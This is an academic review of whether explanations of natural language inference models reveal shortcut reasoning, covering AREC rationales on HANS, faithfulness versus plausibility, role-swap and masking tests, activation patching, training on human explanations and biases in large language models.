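In AREC's results, people accept explanations from models that fail in the same way as the overlap heuristic. Explanations from BERT and ESIM both had over 90% agreement with people on HANS's entailed items, but BERT labelled only 17% of the non-entailed items correctly and ESIM less than 2%.

For example, in an item from McCoy and colleagues, the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer." A model that only matches identical words links *actor*, *advised* and *lawyer* in the premise to the same words in the second sentence. A careful reader would want the same links, because the actor advises the lawyer in both sentences. A judge has reason to object only when the roles differ between the sentences, as in the earlier example of the president and the doctor.

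ESIM and DA both answered "entailment" on nearly all non-entailed items, as the overlap heuristic predicts. Yet on the entailed items, annotators accepted ESIM's processes more than twice as often as DA's. The agreement ratio therefore can't measure how much a model relies on overlap. It depends on which links AREC finds sufficient for each model's answer, and these can differ greatly between two models that make the same mistakes.

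### How much a verdict should change one's opinion

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the check, that a decision rests on sound reasoning. Let a be the rate at which judges accept explanations of sound decisions, and b the rate at which they accept explanations of shortcut decisions. Once the judges have accepted an explanation, the probability of sound reasoning is:

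P(sound | accepted) = p · a / [ p · a + (1 − p) · b ]

For a rejected explanation, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b. The table uses illustrative values of 50% for p and 95% for a.

| How often judges accept a shortcut's explanation (b) | Probability of sound reasoning after acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 25% | 79% | 6% |

In the first row, the judges' acceptance changes the probability by about one percentage point, because they would probably have accepted the explanation either way. In the second row, the judges are no better at recognising sound reasoning, but their acceptance is much stronger evidence because they would usually have rejected a shortcut.

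The two values of b are close to ESIM's agreement ratios, which were 91% on entailed items and 24% on non-entailed ones. The value of a is a guess because none of the three models handled HANS soundly, so the study couldn't measure how often judges would accept a good model's explanations.

Collecting more verdicts helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If people accepted all 20 of 20 independent explanations, the 51% would rise to about 75%. But the verdicts on HANS are not independent, since many items share a template. The calculation also assumes that the small difference between 95% and 90% is known. If people accepted shortcut explanations 95% of the time too, no number of verdicts would distinguish the two kinds of model.

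Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar problem as a hypothesis test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They judge a test by its sensitivity, which is how often it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity, which is how often it gives no alarm when the behaviour is absent. If a rejected explanation counts as an alarm for a shortcut, the first row of the table has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 95%. These add up to 105%, while random guessing always gives 100%. The second row adds up to 170%.

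Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear cannot guarantee any improvement on guessing. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A method is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

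Suppose two models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces both scores to be 1. But a small increase in x above 1 raises f and lowers g, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all the models that a reasonably flexible network could represent, so a method might still do well on the models that training usually produces. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. The theorem does not cover AREC, which selects links rather than dividing the output among them. It does show that explanations can fail to differ because of the method, a problem that better judges could not correct.

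### What disagreement can mean

Rejection seems more informative than acceptance in the table, since it lowers the probability of sound reasoning to 33% even in the weak case. This result assumes that judges reject only 5% of explanations of sound decisions. In practice, a rejection can mean that the model used a shortcut, that the explanation was unfaithful or incomplete, or that the model reasoned soundly in a way the judge did not expect.

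An explanation method that leaves out necessary pairs weakens the evidence against a model much more than the evidence for it. Suppose the method leaves out a necessary pair so often that judges accept only 65% of the explanations of sound decisions, while b stays at 25%. Acceptance still raises the probability of sound reasoning to 72%, compared with 79% earlier, but rejection now lowers it only to 32%, instead of 6%.

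When a model reaches a label through sound reasoning that human judges did not expect, the problem lies in the judges' standard, because a label can have more than one good reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises comparisons with a single human explanation for this reason and recommends evaluations that allow for several valid explanations.

It is also unclear whether we should expect better models to use people's reasons. In five of the six datasets that Carton and colleagues studied, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler models, though RoBERTa was generally the most accurate. RoBERTa may use helpful context that people didn't mark, or it may just perform poorly on fragments of text.

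How much a missing pair counts against a model also depends on the model's design. In AREC's professor example, the rationale matched the two nouns but not *saw* with *saw*, which is fairly strong evidence against DA. Jiang and colleagues applied DA's co-attention directly to word embeddings and left out an optional component that lets words in the same sentence influence each other. The vector for *professor* is therefore the same whether the professor saw, thanked or avoided the lawyer, so the noun pairs carry no information about the verb. If AREC blocks the link between the two verbs and the output hardly changes, DA probably did not need to compare them. However, DA adds up its results for each sentence before the final layer, and that layer could in principle detect indirectly that both sentences contain the same verb.

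In BERT, the vector for *lawyer* can already reflect that someone saw the lawyer, because AREC doesn't mask attention within a sentence. Matching *lawyer* with *lawyer* might therefore also compare the verbs. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the version of BERT they used does well on grammatical tests that require telling a subject from an object. So BERT has access to this kind of information, but its errors on HANS show that it often doesn't use it.

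Suppose, again only for illustration, that the verb pair is missing 80% of the time when a model ignores the verb. When the model compares the verbs, the pair is missing 20% of the time for DA and 50% of the time for BERT. If the probability that the model ignores the verb starts at 50%, a missing pair raises it to 80% for DA but only to 62% for BERT. The direction of this difference is an inference from the two designs, and no experiment on HANS has confirmed it yet.

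### The case for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not test an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it seems good. They reason that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with human-marked reasons doesn't test faithfulness either, because those reasons record what a model should do, and an explanation must also be accurate when the model is wrong.

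Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe that it describes how the program made its prediction.

They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model used. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) suggests evaluating explainable AI (XAI) partly by how well people and the system complement each other on a task. This would be a good measure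 of usefulness but not of faithfulness, because the system with random highlights would pass.

The same confusion can occur when researchers inspect a few explanations and find them reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports the argument that such a check assesses only the model's accuracy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, whose true mechanism need not be plausible. If the mechanism is implausible, an accurate explanation of it should look implausible too.

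A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, shows that faithfulness in the usual sense is not enough either. It examines two-network models like that of Lei and co-authors. Suppose a film review says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selecting network might classify the review as negative because of the word *Iran*, then pass on only *disappointed*. The rationale is faithful in the sense that the second network received nothing else, but it leaves out the word that determined the classification.

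The pattern of selected words can also carry a hidden signal. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict such models' decisions using only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and co-authors' design, the classifier was right 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%. This shows that the design allowed the second network to use the positions, but not that the network did so.

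Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a requirement they call aligned faithfulness. An explanation must describe the model's process accurately, and the process must behave as people reading the explanation will assume. The requirement does not involve matching words. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, likewise say that an explanation's success depends on both what it contains and what the reader understands from it.

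### How far AREC's defence holds

Jiang and colleagues cite this debate and defend their own check. They argue that because their experiments have already shown that AREC is faithful, the plausibility of its rationales reflects the model's "power of alignment detection", that is, whether it uses the right word pairs to make its prediction.

The order of the argument is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgment as evidence of faithfulness, which Jiang and colleagues do not do. The second paper even says that users who understand the steps a model took will judge whether those steps are plausible by comparing them with their own knowledge of the correct steps. AREC's annotators did something close to this.

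Faithfulness is hard to establish. Sun describes it as an open validation problem, because researchers can test it only through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and somebody can nearly always find an input on which the explanation and the model differ. They suggest asking instead for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful.

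By that standard, the support for AREC is weakest on HANS, where the human check needs it. For two of the three models, keeping only the highest-scoring links preserved the output better when the scores were plain co-attention weights than when they came from AREC. The average distances (lower is better) were 0.48 for co-attention and 0.60 for AREC with DA, and 0.51 and 0.73 with ESIM. AREC did better only with BERT, at 0.53 against 0.61. The final rationales for DA also moved its logits further on HANS (0.50) than on SNLI (0.36). The low agreement for DA may therefore be partly due to less accurate explanations.

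As further evidence for faithfulness, Jiang and colleagues report that forcing the models to match words by their grammatical roles improves accuracy on HANS. This supports the claim that the links affect the output, but it doesn't show that the original rationales listed every link that mattered.

The defence also has a problem with completeness. For highlighted words, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend much the same order of steps as AREC, with the decision first and the search for a sufficient selection second. But they stress that the selection is only supporting evidence for the decision and need not include everything the model considered. The acceptance rule for AREC's annotators treats a rationale as a complete account, so they can reject an explanation that works exactly as its designers intended.

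For an accepted rationale, the defence supports the modest conclusion that the links that suffice for the model's answer include the ones a person would need. That is useful to know, and DA often fails to meet even this condition. But it doesn't show what the model does with the links. A model that checks who advised whom and one that only counts matching words can both rely on *actor*–*actor*, *advised*–*advised* and *lawyer*–*lawyer*, and even a perfectly faithful alignment rationale would then be the same for both.

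## Which further tests separate reasoning from an exploited bias?

Researchers can test whether a model checks who advised whom or only matches words by changing the sentences, or the links between them, and seeing whether the label changes as it should.

The premise "The president advised the doctor" doesn't entail the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president", but a model that relies on word overlap answers "entailment". This pair therefore works well for testing whether a model reasons or exploits a bias. Researchers can hide the premise, swap the roles in it, edit the words that the explanation names, or force the model to align different words.

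### Hiding the premise

The hypothesis "The doctor advised the president" doesn't indicate the label without its premise. If a model still answers "entailment" with nearly the same probability after the premise is removed, it probably didn't need the premise. If its answer changes, the model didn't decide from the hypothesis alone, but it may still have relied on word overlap between the two sentences.

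Kavumba and colleagues ran this test on two versions of T0, a text-to-text model with 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version to give only a label and the other to add a reason, as in "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse." Given both premise and hypothesis, the label-only version scored 87.2% on e-SNLI and the explaining version 90.9%. Without the premise, the label-only version still scored 63.7%, while the explaining version fell to 33.1%, which is chance level. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the explaining version did not learn to use superficial cues.

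That conclusion may be too strong. If the explaining version answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing, it would also score about a third, even if it used cues in the hypothesis when it had both sentences. Counting its answers for each label would show whether this happened.

A high score without part of the input can also be misleading, because the model may have inferred the missing part. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined this by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the answer choices without the question in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, none of them for NLI. In one example, the choices are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling,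 and answer accordingly.

Balepur and colleagues therefore also had the models guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer and the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the choices alone, but only 6% met the stricter definition. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the validation items.

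The 6% may be too low. Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model could have recognised the choices and remembered the question. The model may also have chosen its answer without using the question it wrote as a guess.

Their method would need some changes for NLI, because many premises could go with any hypothesis. A model that guessed the premise "The president advised the doctor" from the hypothesis alone would probably have memorised the item. It would be more useful to check whether the label follows from general knowledge, as it does for "The campaign was sentient" in SPR.

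### Swapping the roles

A model that correctly rejects the president and doctor pair has gone against the overlap heuristic once, but it might just tend to answer "non-entailment" or follow some other crude rule. Four premises for the same hypothesis, "The doctor advised the president", can separate these possibilities. The table shows whether each premise entails the hypothesis and which answers three crude rules would produce.

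| Premise | Correct answer | Overlap: all the words match | Order: the nouns come in the same order | Voice: a passive means entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president advised the doctor. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The president was advised by the doctor. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The doctor advised the president. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The doctor was advised by the president. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

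Each of the three rules gets two of the four right, as does a model that always gives the same answer. To get all four right, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with the voice of the verb. A model that does this isn't following any of the three rules on these sentences, but it may still have memorised the two sentence patterns, as BERT may have done when McCoy and colleagues trained it on HANS-type items. A convincing test therefore needs sentence structures that are missing from the training data, and new nouns and verbs.

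If a model answers "yes" to all four, it isn't using the difference in roles, at least for these sentences. The test can't show whether the model failed to work out the roles or worked them out and then ignored them.

For the Counterfactually-Augmented NLI dataset, people made similar edits to ordinary NLI data, changing either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. Kavumba and colleagues tested a label-only version of T5-3B, which scored 91.7% on e-SNLI, 88.9% on pairs with an edited hypothesis, and only 69.6% on pairs with an edited premise.

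Cues in the hypothesis could explain much of this gap. When editors change only the premise, any cue in the hypothesis remains and now points to the wrong label. When they change the hypothesis, they may remove the old cue or add one for the new label. The edited premises could also be harder for other reasons, so the gap alone does not measure how much the model relies on cues.

### Editing the words that the explanation names

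Suppose that an explanation of the original pair names only the matches *doctor*–*doctor* and *president*–*president*, and that the model has answered "entailment". Three edits would test this explanation:

- **Replace *doctor* with *lawyer* in both sentences.** The words still match and the roles are still reversed, so the answer should stay the same. If it changes, the model may have learned something about the word *doctor* itself.
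- **Replace *doctor* with *physician* in the hypothesis only.** The meaning barely changes, but one exact match disappears. If the model drops its answer of "entailment", it probably relied on identical words.
- **Replace *advised* with *thanked* in the hypothesis only.** The explanation didn't name this word. If the edit changes the output as much as edits to the nouns do, the explanation left out something important.

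A test that edits the words an explanation named must also edit words it didn't name, for comparison, because almost any edit can change a model's output a little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used random words as this baseline in their tests on tweets.

Zang and Liu (2024), in *Explanation based Bias Decoupling Regularization for Natural Language Inference*, tested a BERT model trained on SNLI by replacing words in e-SNLI's test items with automatically chosen synonyms. Accuracy fell noticeably when they replaced words that people had mentioned in their explanations, especially words that occurred in only one of the two sentences. Replacing other words had less effect.

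The experiment offers little support for treating the unmentioned words as potential biases, as Zang and Liu do, because BERT depended on those words less. Its drop in accuracy when the mentioned words were replaced with synonyms isn't a sign of good reasoning either. A synonym should leave the label unchanged, so a model that followed the meaning would have kept its accuracy, unless the automatic synonyms were poor.

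People's explanations also often contain words that give away the label. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the human explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. *Sleeping* is a good reason for the label, but it is also one of SNLI's strongest cues for contradiction. If editing *sleeping* changes the prediction, the word mattered, but the model may have either compared it with the premise or used it only as a cue. A further test is to keep *sleeping* and change the premise to a dog lying in bed with its eyes closed. A model that still answers "contradiction" is probably using the word as a cue.

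### Forcing the model to align different words

Edits change the sentences, so a model may react to the new words themselves. Jiang and colleagues kept the sentences the same and changed which words the model could align. If the models made errors on HANS because they matched identical words regardless of role, preventing those matches should correct the errors.

To find the roles, they used a semantic role labeller, a program that identifies each predicate in a sentence and marks who or what fills its roles. Their procedure has three steps:

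1. The labeller processes both sentences. In the premise, *the president* is argument 0 of *advised* (the one who advises) and *the doctor* is argument 1 (the one who receives advice). In the hypothesis, the two are reversed.
2. A program builds a mask over the co-attention. It lets the model align only identical predicates and phrases with the same role.
3. The NLI model runs with this mask. Its weights and design stay as they were, and there is no further training.

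In the example, the mask removes the links *doctor*–*doctor* and *president*–*president* but leaves *advised*–*advised*. It lets the model compare the two advisers, *president* and *doctor*, and the two people advised, *doctor* and *president*. Since the words in each pair differ, the model now answers "non-entailment".

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change for all of HANS. Each cell covers 5,000 items.

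| Items | DA | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 2.66 → 88.24 | 0.18 → 99.10 | 43.02 → 96.26 |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1.76 → 25.88 | 0.12 → 32.28 | 2.94 → 29.44 |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 3.00 → 3.28 | 4.22 → 5.30 | 3.82 → 0.24 |
| Entailed, lexical overlap | 97.18 → 93.66 | 99.68 → 93.94 | 98.82 → 96.24 |
| Entailed, subsequence | 96.02 → 96.64 | 98.76 → 96.76 | 100.00 → 99.36 |
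| Entailed, constituent | 97.62 → 96.36 | 99.60 → 99.42 | 99.86 → 99.74 |

The results on the lexical overlap items strongly support the diagnosis. The mask didn't change the models' weights, so they could already answer "non-entailment" when the words they compared were different, but they had been comparing the wrong words. The mask also didn't just push every answer towards "non-entailment", because accuracy on the entailed overlap items fell by only 3 to 6 points.

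The subsequence items improved much less, perhaps because the mask doesn't block the misleading match. The dancer is *the doctor near the actor* in the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and *the actor* in the hypothesis "The actor danced". These phrases have the same role, so the mask allows the model to match *actor* with *actor*. Jiang and colleagues don't analyse these items separately, so this explanation is an inference from how the mask works.

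On the constituent items, the mask made almost no difference to DA and ESIM, but BERT fell from about 191 correct answers to 12. In the earlier example "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the matches for *artist* and *slept* already fit the roles, so the mask keeps them and doesn't make the model account for *if*. The mask may have lowered BERT's score by cutting direct links between *if* and the hypothesis.

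Wrong alignments therefore explain the errors on the overlap items well, those on the subsequence items partly, and those on the constituent items not at all. The rise in BERT's average over all of HANS, from 58.08% to 70.21%, does not show these differences.

The labeller identified who did what to whom, so the improvement also doesn't mean that the models learned to do this. Even DA, which ignores word order and only compared the words it was given, got 88% of the non-entailed overlap items right with the mask. The NLI model can handle role swaps only as part of the combined system.

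Jiang and colleagues report the mask's effect only on HANS, where most words of the hypothesis have an exact match in the premise. The mask could do harm on SNLI. In the earlier example about passengers in a car and people in a store, it would block the useful match between *driving* and *walk through* because they are different predicates.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Cengiz and Yuret, who trained BERT on NLI and semantic role labelling together. Their model scored 71% on the non-entailed overlap items, 13% on the subsequence items and 25% on the constituent items. It did worse than the mask on the first two groups but much better on the constituent items, perhaps because joint training changes the whole network, not only the links between the sentences. The two studies used different training resources, so the comparison is rough.

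### Changing what the network has computed

Activation patching changes the information that words exchange, whereas a mask controls which words can exchange it. Researchers run a model on two prompts, a base and a donor, and save its internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). Then they run the base prompt again, replace one word's activation at one layer with the one from the donor run, and see whether the answer changes.

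*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules, measures the effect as:

R = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD donor − LD base)

LD is the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B. If LD is −2 for the base prompt, 3 for the donor and 2 after the patch, R is 0.8, meaning the patch moved LD 80% of the way to the donor's value. The study counts a changed answer only if A and B together still have a probability of at least 30%, which excludes patches that break the model.

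*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used patching to study roles in active and passive sentences. The language model OLMo-2-13B completed prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The donor prompt had *linguist* in place of *actor*. Patching worked best at the subject in the early layers and at the last word of the prompt in the later layers. This suggests that the network had moved the information to the last word to produce the answer.

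This is not an NLI task, and the model could complete the prompt by copying the noun that isn't *student*. But the method would suit the president and doctor pair. The hypothesis stays the same, the base premise is "The president advised the doctor" and the donor premise is "The doctor advised the president." The two premises contain the same words, so their activations differ mainly in which noun has which role. If a patch at one of the nouns changes the label from "non-entailment" to "entailment", the information at that position affects the label. Trying the same patch with other verbs and sentence structures would be a further check, because a patch that works for one sentence may only transfer a word's position.

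Patching works only if the model answers the two prompts differently. A model that relies on the overlap heuristic says "entailment" both times, so LD donor − LD base is close to zero and R can't be interpreted. Patching is therefore most useful after a model has passed the role-swap test, to find out how it passed.

Removing a component can give misleading results when other components do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites earlier findings that most attention heads in a model can be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance. If switching off one head doesn't affect the answer, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have taken over.

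### Does training on human reasons remove shortcuts?

If people's reasons differ from a model's shortcuts, training the model on those reasons might replace the shortcuts. Four studies tried this with e-SNLI's explanations, and their results ranged from clear improvement to clear harm.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT to pay more attention to the words in people's explanations. For each pair, they gave every word that occurs in the explanation an equal share of a target distribution d, and every other word zero. In the example of the swimming dog, the explanation contains *dog*, *sleeping* and *swims*. *Dog* occurs in both sentences, so there are four targets of 0.25 each. The model then minimises:

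total loss = NLI loss + (λ / H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to word i from the marker at the start of the input. BERT uses this marker's final vector to choose the label. H is the number of supervised heads, and λ is the weight of the new term. Stacey and colleagues tried the heads of the last layer one by one and found that supervising the best three worked well. They repeated the training with 25 random seeds.

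Accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on SNLI, from 79.36% to 80.15% on its Hard part, and by almost a point on MultiNLI. When the researchers shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, Hard accuracy fell to 78.84%, below ordinary BERT's, so the gain came from the content of the explanations. ANLI accuracy did not improve. The HANS score rose from 56.83% to 58.42%, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven datasets.

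Zang and Liu used the explanations to sort words into three classes. Words outside the explanation count as bias. Words in the explanation get a moderate weight if they occur in both sentences and the highest weight if they occur in only one. BERT learns to predict these classes and to direct its attention accordingly. It also makes one prediction from the keywords and another from the supposed biases, and learns to match its main prediction to the two combined.

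This raised accuracy on Hard SNLI to 80.41% and on HANS to 58.96%. Only part of the gain came from the explanations, because Zang and Liu also changed how BERT combines its word vectors before choosing a label. That change alone gave a HANS score of 58.00% in one of their tables and 57.00% in another.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to write an explanation after the label. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs, with five random seeds for each combination of model and data size. The explanations often helped when there was little training data. With more data, they tended to make the models rely more on artifacts, although the results varied a good deal between models. Kavumba and colleagues also put the label before the explanation, but used larger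 models.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the explanations and then with them. Kavumba and colleagues' HANS scores are for the overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order. These scores probably cover only non-entailed items, since a model that followed the heuristics would score about 50% if entailed items were included.

| Study and model | Training data | Hard SNLI | HANS |
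|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues, BERT | 550,152 pairs | 79.36 → 80.15 | 56.83 → 58.42 |
| Zang and Liu, BERT | e-SNLI | 79.36 → 80.41 | 56.83 → 58.96 |
| Ross and colleagues, BART-large | 1,000 pairs | 73.7 → 75.2 | 50.2 → 50.6 |
| Ross and colleagues, BART-base | 10,000 pairs | 71.6 → 69.5 | 52.3 → 50.2 |
| Kavumba and colleagues, T5-3B | A third of e-SNLI and ANLI | 84.0 → 89.7 | 94.2 / 46.3 / 38.6 → 94.2 / 30.3 / 17.1 |
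| Kavumba and colleagues, T0 | A third of e-SNLI and ANLI | 83.0 → 84.5 | 97.9 / 20.5 / 24.3 → 95.9 / 37.9 / 53.9 |

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tests measure different shortcuts. Hard SNLI mostly measures reliance on cues in the hypothesis, and HANS measures reliance on overlap. T5-3B improved by almost 6 points on Hard SNLI but lost 16 to 22 points on two of the three HANS groups, so the same training can reduce reliance on one shortcut and increase reliance on another. Ross and colleagues compared the effect of explanations across all their models and amounts of data, and found that the changes on HANS correlated at only 0.27 with the changes on the counterfactual pairs, so a gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

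Explanations help less with overlap, plausibly because they name words but rarely say which ones the model should compare or what role each has. For the president and doctor pair, a person would probably mention the president, the doctor and the advising, and a model that matches identical words already uses all three. The training labels also do little to discourage the overlap heuristic, since Ross and colleagues found that high overlap was more strongly tied to entailment in SNLI than any single word was to any label.

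The amount of data matters too. With 1,000 pairs, an explanation adds information that the labels don't provide. With many more pairs, the model can learn the artifacts well, and writing explanations may do little to discourage this. That would fit the results of Ross and colleagues but not those of Stacey and colleagues, who saw gains with the whole training set. The results may differ because of how the models use explanations. Supervised attention changes how much weight the model gives each word when it predicts the label. A model that writes its explanation after the label has already chosen the label, so the explanation can affect that choice only through what the model learned in training.

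Model size may also affect how much explanations help. Within a family of models, Ross and colleagues generally found that explanations helped the larger model more, or hurt it less. Kavumba and colleagues used T5-3B, which is about four times the size of Ross and colleagues' largest models, but they also trained on ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool models. Either difference could explain T5-3B's gains on Hard SNLI. T0 is larger than T5-3B and gained less there, but memory limits forced the team to train it with a quarter of T5-3B's batch size and input length.

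Ross and colleagues repeated the BART-large experiment with each explanation attached to the wrong pair. Accuracy on Hard SNLI fell by 1.8 points, whereas the correct explanations had raised it by 1.6, so the content of the explanations mattered on that test set. On HANS, the mismatched explanations raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the correct ones by 0.4. Both gains are too small to be good evidence that the model learned to reason about roles.

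"Robustness" can also mean resistance to deliberate changes in wording. Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, trained one network to write an explanation and a BERT classifier to choose the label from the explanation alone. They attacked this system and ordinary BERT with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. When TextFooler could edit the hypothesis, it changed the label in 88.5% of cases for ordinary BERT and 81.5% for the best explaining system. On unedited items, the explaining system was slightly less accurate than ordinary BERT (88.0% against 90.1%).

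This attack tests whether a model keeps the same label after edits that preserve the meaning, while HANS tests whether the label changes when the meaning does. A model that ignored word order could handle synonym substitutions well and still fail every role swap. An explanation can also omit the information that determines the label. Koulakos and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park."

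When a model is trained on human explanations, its agreement with people is no longer independent evidence of sound reasoning, because the training directly rewards that agreement. The supervised attention of Stacey and colleagues matched earlier systems built to predict which words people would use in their explanations. Yet BERT trained with the same approach scored 58% on HANS, where a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

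## Do the explanations that language models write reveal their shortcuts?

A large language model can label the president and doctor pair without any training on an NLI dataset, and it will write a reason for its label when asked. Its shortcuts may then come from the general text it learned from rather than the habits of crowd workers. Its explanation is much easier to read than a list of word pairs, but nobody has measured whether the stated reasons affected the label.

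### Biases from pretraining

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) documented two biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which newer models have since replaced. One is attestation bias, the tendency to answer "entailment" when the training text probably supports the hypothesis, regardless of the premise.

In their main dataset, the premise and hypothesis mention the same two people or things but relate them differently. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The team replaced the relation in each premise with a random one, which changed this premise to "George Bush resided in Texas." The new premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is as familiar as before. In a manual check, 86.6% of altered pairs were not entailments, 9.6% still were,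 and the rest were unclear.

McKenna and colleagues also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. The models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had labeled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so the bias doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The team also reports that the models use names to retrieve memorized statements, even though the names have no bearing on whether one sentence follows from the other.

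The second bias is toward word frequency: the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. Relying on frequency often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailments often go from the specific to the general, as from *sprint* to *run*. SNLI's workers left a similar artifact when they replaced *dog* with *animal*. However, the frequency bias reflects how people use language in general, so removing artifacts from an NLI dataset would not remove the bias from the model.

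*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attestation bias has a similar effect to the cues that the hypothesis-only test detects, but a different origin. It can be detected by asking the model whether the hypothesis is true, without training a classifier. A model can therefore still score well from memory on a dataset without giveaway words. McKenna and colleagues found that some models did little better than chance when the correct labels went against the bias.

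An explanation could expose this bias. If a model answered "entailment" for the altered Bush pair and wrote that he had been governor, a reader would see that this isn't in the premise. But the model could also write that a politician who resided in Texas is a politician from Texas. That sounds like an inference from the premise, and the reader might not notice that he isn't described as a politician in the premise.

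### Explanations as further output

A model writes an explanation word by word, as it writes any other text, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation describes what caused the label.

An explanation written after the label can't have influenced it, but may still describe the decision accurately. In chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning first, so the label may depend on that text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which is faithfulness in the usual sense, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the answer depend on the text. Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can omit something important, such as a cue that led the model to write it.

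### Inserting a word that changes the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The test inserts a word into one of the sentences and runs the model again. If the label changes, the inserted word evidently affected it, and the new explanation should mention that word.

In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that not all men are tall. When the team changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention *blue*.

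The omission rate is:

omission rate = explanations that omit the inserted word / insertions that change the label

The researchers tested T5-base, a small model by current standards, in four set-ups that varied whether one network or two produced the label and explanation, and whether the explanation depended on the label. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words chosen by a network trained to find insertions that would change the label. On e-SNLI, the explanations omitted the inserted word in 41% to 60% of cases, with no consistent ranking of the four set-ups. The researchers also checked 800 explanations for paraphrases of the inserted word and found none.

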